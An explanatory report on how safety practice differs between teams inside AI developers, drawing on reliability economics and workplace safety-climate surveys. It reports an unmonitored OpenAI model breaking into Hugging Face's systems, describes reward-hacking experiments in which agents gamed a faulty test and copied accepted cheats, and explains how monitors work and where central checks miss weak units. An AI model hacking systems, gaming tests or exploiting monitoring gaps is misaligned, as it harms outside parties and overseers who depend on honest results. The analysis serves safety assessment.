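# Differences in safety practice between teams inside AI developers

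## How an AI developer's safety rules reach its teams

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which model capabilities would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and which safeguards the company must have in place once a model has those capabilities. Many teams with different jobs, deadlines and managers then have to carry out the policy, and some may do it worse than others. The company's actual safety could match its written policy, its average team or its worst team, and an outsider would need to look at different evidence in each case to assess it.

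### The frameworks and who has them

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with a published framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had made the Seoul promise but had no framework at that time: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

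All twelve documents cover safeguards for releasing a model and some form of accountability, but only nine define capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the same voluntary documents. Because SB 53 requires compliance, a company may be in breach if even one of its teams ignores the framework.

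It is often hard to tell whether a company has complied with its safety commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers, a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score only 54%, triple the median. The review attributes the low scores partly to commitments too vague to check. Five of the biggest developers had published fuller versions of their frameworks by July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. When a rule is vague, the people who apply it decide what it means, and two teams can interpret it differently without either thinking it has broken the rule.

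### Who does what

The lines of authority are fairly clear at the top. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, approves relevant development and release decisions, and receives reports of noncompliance.

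Below that level, both companies mostly write "we will" without naming a team. In a passage quoted by METR, Amazon makes "the development team" responsible for applying safeguards, wording that suggests there is only one such team.

The "we" in a developer's safety rules covers groups that have little in common. Pretraining teams build the base model by training it to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement-learning teams then let the model attempt tasks and reward it when it succeeds. Each attempt takes place in an *environment*, which consists of the task, the tools the model may use and the program that grades the result. Many groups may be building environments at once. Evaluation teams test models for dangerous capabilities. Security teams protect the networks and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Product teams make models available to customers.

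Other engineers run AI tools for the company's own staff. Anthropic's policy names these tools as something a strong safety argument has to account for, because they can have fewer restrictions than products. Contractors may write tasks, grade answers or run tests under their own managers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the new laws, includes screening and regular training for contractors as well as employees. These measures control who gets access much more than how people work once they have it. An acquired business arrives with its own code and habits, and may keep them for a while.

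Responsibilities also move between teams, sometimes in ways that outsiders can't follow. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### One rule, followed down

OpenAI's rule on monitoring is a good one to trace, because the company has described most of the steps.

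OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a general requirement that a model with "Critical" capability have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm while the company is still developing it. An appendix gives examples of these safeguards, including a second AI system that monitors the model's actions. In April 2025 the requirement was theoretical, since OpenAI had no model at that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1.

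OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as the company's Sol model. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools.

Someone then has to build the monitor and connect each run to it. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI says this takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. Some groups therefore need much more compute than others to follow the same rule, and a group that needs a lot and has a deadline has a motive to look for an exemption.

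In the last step, a handful of people apply OpenAI's statement about minimizing severe harm by deciding whether to stop a colleague's run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

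Teams could diverge at two or more points on this route. Someone has to decide whether a given run "involves tools", and OpenAI does not say who. Someone also has to decide, under time pressure, what counts as conclusive.

The earlier form of the rule had a larger gap. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not applied it to every run with tools. Then, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model that was not being monitored broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. By that account, the model could go unmonitored without any team breaking the rule.

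The clean-up is more informative about teams. In its research clusters, OpenAI halted frontier-model runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could restart. Some resumed under new controls and others needed further changes. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Evidently the setups differed too much for a single decision to cover them all. But differences between workloads are not necessarily differences between teams, and these may have had more to do with old infrastructure than with how careful people were.

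OpenAI has since proposed extending the duty to individual training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

### Four terms

A *unit* is the smallest group that decides for itself how to carry out a safety rule. It may be a team, a group that builds training environments, a contractor, or a group running a fleet of AI agents. Which group counts as the unit depends on the rule. If a central system forces every employee to use two-factor login, the whole company is one unit for that rule. For monitoring, the unit may be whoever launches the run.

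The *stated policy* is what the developer says all its units do, in published or internal rules. The *effective safety level* is the protection the organization actually provides against a given harm, whatever its policy. This level can differ between harms, since a company can be very good at preventing theft of its weights but poor at containing its own models.

*Spread* means the differences in safety practice between units of one organization, excluding those the organization's policy calls for. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with sandboxes central to research and protection against misuse central to external release. If a research group and a product group work differently for that reason, the difference does not count as spread. Measuring spread therefore means comparing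 what each unit does with what the policy requires of that unit.

A company-wide failure rate doesn't show whether safety practice differs between teams or between people within them. Suppose a company has ten environment groups that each launch 100 runs a month, and 100 of the 1,000 runs go unmonitored. If every group has one careless engineer who leaves ten runs unmonitored, all ten groups have the same 10% failure rate, so the spread between groups is zero and the differences are between people within each group. If nine groups monitor every run and the tenth monitors none, the company-wide rate is still 10%, but all of the difference is between groups. A reminder to all staff might help in the first case, but in the second it would mostly reach people who already monitor their runs.

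Safety rules also change over time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. An assessor who visited one OpenAI group before the Hugging Face breach and another in September could well have found different monitoring in each, even if both had always followed the rules. Groups are comparable only at the same date, or at least under the same version of the rule.

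So far, we can mostly only guess how much safety practice varies between teams inside AI developers. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University said that employees in different offices of a global organization may have different ideas of what is appropriate with AI systems. That is plausible, but he was talking about organizations in general and was not reporting a measurement.

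### Three answers to the main question

One view is that a developer's written policy determines how safely its teams work in practice. This is most plausible where the company enforces the policy through shared systems that no team can bypass, such as a computing cluster that blocks unmonitored runs. Anyone who grades a developer by its written policy alone is assuming this view, knowingly or not.

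A developer's overall safety may depend on its average team. If small amounts of harm come from many teams, one bad team among fifty makes the total only slightly worse.

The remaining answer is that a developer is only as safe as its weakest team. A thief who wants the model's weights needs only one badly guarded copy, and a model trying to get out of its test environment needs only one badly built sandbox. Care taken by other teams doesn't fix these weaknesses, though a *central check*, a safeguard run outside the team such as a release gate or an automated scan, can catch the mistake. The right answer may therefore depend on the harm and on how weaknesses add up.

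Anthropic makes a similar-sounding argument about whole companies in its policy, writing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That argument relies on competition between firms, so it doesn't necessarily apply to teams inside one company. Those teams share a chief executive who can order all of them to stop, as OpenAI's pause showed.

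### Four kinds of failure

Only some kinds of incident at an AI developer are evidence for the weakest-unit answer. The following invented examples, all about a monitoring rule, show the differences between four kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Local departure | One or a few units broke a rule that the others kept | One environment group switches monitoring off to meet a deadline, while nine others leave it on |
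| Organization-wide weakness | Most units, or the leadership, fell short in the same way | Management lets every group skip monitoring in the month before a launch |
| Shared defect | A fault in a common tool or system reached many units at once | A software update stops the monitor from recording network traffic in every group's runs |
| Missing rule | No clear rule existed, or nobody was responsible for it | The rule mentions training runs, nobody has decided whether it covers tests, and a model misbehaves in a test |

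Most safety failures inside a developer fall into one of four categories. If there was no clear rule, or nobody was responsible for it, the failure is a missing rule. If there was a rule but the fault lay in a tool that many teams used, it is a shared defect. If the fault lay in what people did, it is a local departure when other teams kept the rule and an organization-wide weakness when they did not. An incident can fit more than one category, as when a shared tool breaks and only one team fails to notice.

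Only a local departure from the rules is direct evidence that the weakest unit sets a developer's level of safety. When a weakness runs across the whole organization, the average and weakest units are in much the same state, so the incident doesn't show which of them sets the level. A shared defect affects careful and careless groups alike, and improving the worst group would not have prevented it. When a rule is missing, units have no agreed standard to fall below. These three kinds of incident can do just as much damage, and they are evidence against the first answer, that the written policy sets the level.

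Even when only one team broke a rule, an account of the failure must also show that harm followed, or was avoided only by luck, and that the other teams were following the rule. Developers have some reason to overstate the other teams' compliance, since a mistake by one team is a more comfortable finding for leaders than a mistake by all of them. The company may have the information needed to check this. Anthropic, for example, promises its board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance and commissions an outside review about once a year. But that review covers whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, not substantive outcomes, so an auditor comparing teams would need much more access than the review requires.

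## Deciding when the weakest team sets the level of safety

One careless team can undo everyone else's work against some harms but hardly matter for others, depending on how the teams' efforts combine. Economists worked out the main possibilities in the 1980s while studying public goods, such as flood defenses that protect everyone in a place no matter who paid for them. Engineers had already run into much the same problem with machine parts.

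### Three rules

Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). This fits a chain in which each person looks after one link. Under the *best-shot* rule, everyone gets as much protection as the largest contribution provides, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). This fits cases where a single success is enough.

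Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* illustrates the rules with a medieval city. In a siege where each family guards its own stretch of wall, the least diligent family decides whether the city falls. If two champions fight, only the best knight counts, and in a long war of attrition the outcome depends on everyone's total effort. A software company can face all three situations. One careless programmer can introduce a security hole, finding holes depends on the combined effort of all the testers, and some problems need one very good expert.

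Real cases often lie between these rules. Hirshleifer's correction to the original paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives a formula for cases between adding up and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, the contributions add up. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the weakest link sets the level. Weights that fall gradually describe a company where the worst team matters most but the others still count.

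For safety, chances of failure are easier to work with than contributions. Let pᵢ be the chance that unit i has a serious failure in a given year, and let qⱼ be the chance that check j misses a failure that reaches it.

| Rule | Chance of harm | Matching hazard at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The largest pᵢ | A thief finds the worst-guarded copy of the model's weights |
| Sum of hazards | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or roughly p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ when every p is small | Any one of many groups makes a training error that damages the model |
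| Layers | p × q₁ × q₂ × … for a failure that must get past every check | A team's dangerous mistake reaches the public only if the release gate also misses it |

The sum-of-hazards formula comes from rocketry. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) recounts that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser then worked out that when a system needs every part to work, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Such a system with 100 parts that are each 99% reliable works about 37% of the time. Under this rule, a company is somewhat less safe than its weakest team, because the other teams can fail too.

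When many teams cause small amounts of harm, such as minor leaks of customer data, overall safety depends on the average team. The total harm is the number of teams times the average harm per team, however unevenly it is spread among them.

### Twenty teams

Suppose a developer has 20 units, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in a year, and the failures are independent. The chance that none of them has a serious failure that year is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, so the company's risk of at least one is about 9.5%.

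A second developer also has 20 units with the same average chance of failure, but 19 of them have a 0.1% chance and one has an 8.1% chance. The company's risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁹ × 0.919, or about 9.8%, which is barely higher than the first developer's.

Todinov (2023) shows in *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?* that if a system needs all of its components, a prediction based on their average reliability is too high whenever the components differ. The proof uses the standard result that unequal positive numbers have a smaller product than the same number of equal ones with the same average. When each component's risk is small, as here, the error is small too.

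But the two companies need different remedies. In the uneven company, one unit accounts for 81% of the expected failures. If managers cut that unit's risk to 0.1%, the same as the others, the company's risk falls from 9.8% to 2.0%. In the even company, cutting one unit's risk to 0.1% lowers the company's risk only from 9.5% to 9.2%, and managers would have to improve all 20 units to reach 2.0%.

Under the sum rule, saying that the weakest unit sets the level of safety is a slight overstatement. That unit may still account for most of the risk, and an assessor who knows only the company's total cannot tell whether it does.

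### When someone is looking for the weak team

A thief chooses where to strike, which changes the sums. Take the same percentages as the chance that one attempt on a unit succeeds.

| What the attacker does | Even company | Uneven company |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one unit at random | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Finds the weakest unit and tries it once | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| Tries every unit | 9.5% | 9.8% |

An attacker who can find the weak unit is 16 times as likely to succeed in the uneven company as in the even one, even though the two companies have the same average and nearly the same total. An attacker with one attempt and no information is equally likely to succeed in either. If the attacker can keep trying until something works, the sum rule applies again and the spread hardly matters.

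The weakest-link rule applies only when the attacker knows a good deal and has few attempts. Grossklags and Johnson (2009) include the first condition in their definition of a weakest-link problem, in which the attacker can identify the target's least protected point after approaching it. An attacker with partial knowledge has a success rate between those of an informed and an uninformed attacker. For example, one who picks the weak unit half the time and otherwise attacks one of the others succeeds about 4.1% of the time.

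Attackers seem to be good at finding weak points. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe criminals concentrating on the most irresponsible internet providers and moving elsewhere only once those providers clean up or shut down. Defenders are often less sure where their own weak points are. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker knows what each kind of attack would cost and always uses the cheapest, while the defender has only rough estimates. The defender can fix the hole after each attack, and the attacker then moves on to the next-cheapest attack.

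In Böhme and Moore's model, it can be sensible for a defender to wait and let attackers reveal the weak points. Their example has 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. At a moderate level of uncertainty, a defender who must choose every defense at the start buys 12. A defender who can add more later buys 9 at first. This second defender suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but earns a return of about 53% on security spending instead of 31%.

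That reasoning depends on each loss being small, in this case 2.5% of the asset's value. It doesn't work for model weights, because a thief who copies them once can keep them. The developer therefore has to find its weakest unit before the first theft.

Reinforcement learning runs a model through many environments, many times over, and strengthens whatever earns reward, so the model has a good chance of encountering a flaw in any one of them. Because it doesn't choose its environments, the model is closer to an attacker that tries every unit than to one that picks a single unit. The sum rule is probably the better guide for errors of this sort.

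### Adding a central check

Now suppose a central check catches 90% of each unit's failures. Each unit's chance of causing harm falls by a factor of ten, and the total falls to about 1.0% in both companies. An attacker who finds the weak unit in the uneven company now has a 0.81% chance of success, down from 8.1%. That is still 16 times the 0.05% in the even company, the same ratio as without the check.

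This assumes that the check works equally well on every unit. But it may not cover the weak unit, for example because that unit's work runs on a separate computing cluster that nobody connected to the scanner. In that case the uneven company's risk is about 8.3%, not 1.0%. Its managers could truthfully report that the check covers 95% of units and catches 90% of the failures in those units, but both figures would be nearly useless for judging the company's safety.

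Differences between checks can help when any one check is enough to stop a failure. Todinov finds that when a system needs only one of several components to work, their average reliability underestimates the system's reliability. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures let 1% through. If one misses 1% and the other 19%, the average is the same but only 0.19% gets through. Both figures assume that the checks miss failures independently. Two scanners built on the same model might well miss the same failures, in which case the better scanner alone sets the level of safety, as in the best-shot rule.

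People may also relax when they know that someone else will catch their mistakes. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how much people free ride, or leave the work to others, under each rule. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot, and the experiments strongly confirmed this. A unit that trusts the release gate might therefore test its own work less. In the 20-unit example, failures would have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit of the gate. That seems unlikely, but a doubling is easy to imagine and would double the harm that gets through.

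### What teams choose for themselves

The calculations so far treat each unit's level of care as fixed. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, asks how much care people would choose if nobody coordinated them. Each person i chooses an effort xᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. Each person therefore tries to maximize P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

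When efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by trying harder than that person does.

Varian also finds that if everyone values the system equally but their costs differ, the level of effort people settle on under the weakest-link rule depends on the highest cost, while the best level for the group depends on the average cost. At an AI developer, the unit with the highest cost might be one whose workloads need an unusual amount of computing power to monitor. Paying for that unit's monitoring out of a central budget could then help the company more than sending the other units another reminder.

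The rules also call for different penalties. Under the sum rule, it is enough to charge the costs of a failure to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, this isn't always enough, and Varian concludes that a set standard of care is needed, with penalties only for those who fall below it. This is an argument for giving every unit the same minimum standard when the hazard is theft.

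Teams in a company are less free than the people in this model, because a manager can give them orders. But managers can only enforce what they can see, so the model probably fits best for safety work that is hard to observe, such as how carefully somebody reads an alert.

### More teams and wider differences

Varian finds that adding people makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. Anderson and Moore conclude from this that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers. More important here, Varian also finds that adding people makes no difference under the weakest-link rule if everyone is identical. Reliability falls because people differ, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds it very hard to be careful.

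Suppose each unit's safety practice has a score, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Statistics can then give a rough estimate of how far the worst unit falls below the mean. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how far the highest of n scores lies from the mean, on average, in standard deviations: (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Because the distribution is symmetrical, the formula also works for the lowest score. It gives about 1.5 for 10 units, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. A table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) supports the last figure, since it lists the expected gap between the best and worst of 100 draws as 5.015 standard deviations, half of which is about 2.5.

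If the mean score is 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the worst of 20 units will score about 51 on average, and the worst of 100 about 45. A developer can therefore raise its worst score by letting fewer units hold a copy of the weights, even if no unit changes how it works. Narrowing the differences between units helps more. With a standard deviation of 5, the worst of 100 units scores about 57, compared with 51 for the worst of 20 when the standard deviation is 10.

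These figures assume that every unit is drawn from the same bell curve. A contractor or a newly acquired business may not be, and the worst unit could then be much further from the average.

Variation between teams can also raise the *average* risk, if risk grows faster and faster as practice gets worse. There is some reason to expect this. If each of three precautions independently halves the risk, a team that skips all three has eight times the risk of one that takes them all. Risk then rises roughly exponentially with the number of precautions skipped.

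When practice follows a bell curve and hazard rises exponentially, hazard follows a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. ReliaWiki's *Lognormal Distribution Functions* gives the median as exp(μ) and the mean as exp(μ + s²/2), where μ is the average of the logarithm and s is its standard deviation. The mean hazard is therefore exp(s²/2) times the median.

| s | Mean hazard compared with the median unit | Share of total hazard in the worst 5% of units |
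|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 5% |
| 1 | 1.65 times | about 26% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | about 64% |

At s = 2, about 84% of units are safer than the average. An assessor who visits one or two typical units would therefore greatly overestimate the company's safety, and would need to visit many more to have a fair chance of finding the bad ones.

The size of this effect depends on s and on the exponential assumption. If hazard rose linearly as practice got worse, spread wouldn't change the mean. MIT OCW's lecture slides *RPRA 5. Data Analysis* describe lognormal distributions as common in risk analysis, but use them for an analyst's uncertainty about a failure rate, not for differences between teams. The uneven company in the example is also rather extreme. Its worst unit has 81 times the hazard of its typical unit. With 20 units, that ratio would usually be about 6 at s = 1 and about 40 at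 s = 2.

### When teams copy one another

The 9.5% and 9.8% figures assume that units fail independently. Suppose instead that all 20 units depend on the same software and always fail together. The even company's chance of having any failure in a year drops from 9.5% to 0.5%, but any failure hits all 20 units. The uneven company's chance can't drop below 8.1%, however closely the failures are linked, because the weak unit alone fails that often.

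Copying works differently, because one unit's failure makes the others more likely to fail. The weakest unit therefore matters more than its own failure rate suggests. Suppose each of the other 19 units repeats a failure one time in five. The chance of at least one failure stays the same, since there has to be a first one to copy. But the expected number of failures a year rises from 0.10 to about 0.48, even if units copy only the original failure. In the uneven company, most of those failures trace back to the weak unit, and bringing it up to the level of the others would cut the number back to about 0.10.

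AI agents working in groups can copy one another very readily. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

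Copying explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and this sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In a cleaner experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1.

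Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Apart from the planted cheater, the cheating neighbors were not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the shared-record experiments. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

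An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. A central release check that catches 90% of failures may therefore protect the public but do much less to stop the failures from spreading inside the company, especially if other teams can see how the rejected work was done.

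Cheating did not always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that nobody could pass honestly, so the temptation to cheat was stronger than in most work.

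These findings apply most directly to units that run fleets of AI agents with a shared record, because Vaid tested only such agents, not people. Older research in social psychology found that people are more willing to break a rule when they see others break it with approval, and from this Vaid predicted that AI agents would respond similarly. The older research makes copying between human teams plausible, particularly when a manager visibly approves one team's shortcut. But the 94% figure comes from AI agents alone and doesn't show how often people would copy. Human teams often can't see each other's work in such detail, and their members can lose their jobs for breaking a rule. To judge whether a weak team's habits could spread, it would help an assessor to find out which other teams can see its work and what happened the last time someone on the weak team took a shortcut.

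## Estimating how much safety practice varies between units of one organization

A developer's weakest unit could be slightly worse than its average unit or far worse, and the calculations above used an assumed gap. Workplace safety researchers have measured such gaps in hospitals and factories. They usually survey employees about *safety climate*, the shared view among a unit's members of how much safety counts in practice. They might ask whether people find it hard to discuss errors, or whether the supervisor still puts safety first when work falls behind schedule.

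### The intraclass correlation

People in the same unit rarely give identical answers, so researchers have to separate differences between units from differences between colleagues. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between units:

ICC = variance between units ÷ (variance between units + variance between people in the same unit)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The ICC is 0 if all units have the same average, and 1 if colleagues always agree but units differ. In the earlier example of ten environment groups that together left 10% of runs unmonitored, the ICC would be 0 if every group had one careless engineer, and 1 if a single group monitored nothing.

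*Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2010) surveyed the clinical staff of a 500-bed Norwegian hospital, and 1,306 of 1,911 people answered. On a safety climate scale from 0 to 100, the variance was 206.3 between people on the same ward, 21.7 between wards in the same department and 12.6 between departments. Wards therefore account for 9% of the total variance of 240.6 and departments for 5%, which gives an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 14% for both levels together.

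An ICC of 10% makes the differences between units look small, partly because it is a share of variance, which is a squared quantity. The standard deviation between units is √0.10, or about 0.32, of the standard deviation among all staff. The worst of 20 units is, on average, about 1.9 between-unit standard deviations below the mean, which is about 0.6 (1.9 × 0.32) of the standard deviation among all staff.

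| ICC | Standard deviation between units, as a fraction of the total | Gap between the worst of 20 units and the mean, in total standard deviations | People in the worst unit who answer more favorably than the company average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 1.0 | 11% |

These figures treat scores as normally distributed, both between units and within them. At the Norwegian hospital, the standard deviation between units was about 5.9 points, so the worst of 20 similar units would score about 11 points below the mean.

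Interviews can easily miss a gap of this size. With an ICC of 10%, an assessor who talks to one person from the worst of 20 units has about a one-in-four chance of hearing an answer better than the company average.

An ICC also measures differences between units only relative to the total variation among staff. Suppose two companies both have an ICC of 10%, but the standard deviation of scores among all staff is 5 points in one and 25 in the other. The worst of 20 units would be about 3 points below the mean in the first company and about 15 in the second.

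### Hospitals and nursing homes

Several other surveys found similar ICCs. *Measuring patient safety culture* (Smits, Wagner and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 1,889 staff in 87 units of 19 Dutch hospitals. *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* (Sorra and Dyer, 2010) used an American database of 50,513 respondents in 2,267 units of 331 hospitals. *Opportunities for improvement in nursing homes* (Deilkås, Hofoss and colleagues, 2019) surveyed all five nursing homes in a Norwegian town and received 288 replies from 34 wards. The review *Application of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) in primary care* includes a Dutch study of 521 caregivers in nursing and residential homes, who worked in 53 teams within nine larger units.

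| Source | Measure | Share of variation between the smaller units | Share of variation between the larger units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deilkås and Hofoss | Safety climate | 9% (wards) | 5% (departments) |
| Smits and colleagues | 11 topics | 4% to 32% (units) | 0% to 6% (hospitals) |
| Sorra and Dyer | 42 single questions | 6% to 23%, average 10% (units) | 2% to 10%, average 5% (hospitals) |
| Deilkås and colleagues | Safety climate | 12% (wards) | Under 1% (nursing homes) |
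| Dutch care homes, in the review | Safety climate | 11% (teams) | 8% (units) |

In all five, the smaller units account for more of the variation than the larger ones. An assessor who compares only departments or only whole organizations would miss much of the variation.

At the Norwegian hospital, however, wards differed from each other more than departments did on only three of seven topics: safety climate, teamwork and opinions of the unit's management. Working conditions differed more between departments. Whether an assessor should compare wards or departments therefore depends on the topic.

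The Dutch hospitals differed from one another most in how they learned from errors and how they reacted to staff who made them. Central systems may explain some of this difference. At the time, staff reported incidents to a central committee in each hospital, and Smits and colleagues suggest that the committee responded in much the same way to reports from any unit. Even on these topics, units differed more than hospitals did.

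The American average of 10% between units probably includes some of the differences between hospitals, because Sorra and Dyer calculated the shares for units and hospitals separately. If it includes all of them, only about 5% of the variation is between units of the same hospital. But they calculated the 10% from single questions, which are noisier than a score averaged over several, and noise lowers the ICC.

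The nursing-home estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 24%, because the sample was small. The differences in safety climate between wards disappeared once Deilkås and colleagues accounted for the staff's age, gender, experience and first language, though differences in working conditions and in opinions of management remained.

It isn't obvious that an assessor should make this adjustment, because patients on a ward with mostly new staff are still at greater risk if inexperience makes the ward less safe. The adjustment is more useful for choosing a remedy, since a ward full of new staff may need training or experienced colleagues, while a ward with a careless manager needs something else. But if people of different ages or backgrounds just answer questionnaires differently, the unadjusted figures exaggerate the real gap.

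Measurement error has the opposite effect and lowers the ICC. The seven safety climate questions in the nursing-home survey had a reliability of 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the variation in scores was noise. If all the noise is between individuals, removing it would raise the ICC from about 12% to about 16%.

Estimates from a small number of wards can also change a lot over time. In *Effectiveness and feasibility of an interprofessional training program to improve patient safety*, a pilot trial that assigned whole wards to groups, differences between wards accounted for 14% of the variation in perceived patient safety before the training and 23% afterwards. For one test of how staff manage errors, the share reached 43% at the last follow-up. The trial may have caused some of the change, since training only some wards can widen the differences between them, and some is probably chance.

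### Work groups in factories

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. The workers answered one set of questions about top management and another about their direct supervisor. Over the next three months, observers made seven randomly timed visits to each group and recorded the percentage of behavior that was safe, such as using protective equipment.

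Within a single plant, the standard deviation of group averages was typically 0.60 on a five-point scale. Some of that spread is chance, because each group had only about ten members, and scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.88. Chance alone would give the group averages a standard deviation of about 0.88/√10, or 0.28. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.53 for the real differences between groups. The worst of a typical plant's 11 groups would then be about 0.8 points below the plant's average.

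Zohar and Luria report an ICC of 17% for groups, but these other figures imply about 25%. Either way, the factory groups differed from one another at least as much as most of the hospital units did.

Supervisors are a likely reason that safety practice varies between units. Procedures never cover every situation, and they conflict with production targets, so each supervisor has to decide which comes first. If a supervisor tells workers to skip some precautions whenever production falls behind, they soon learn to follow the supervisor rather than the company's rules.

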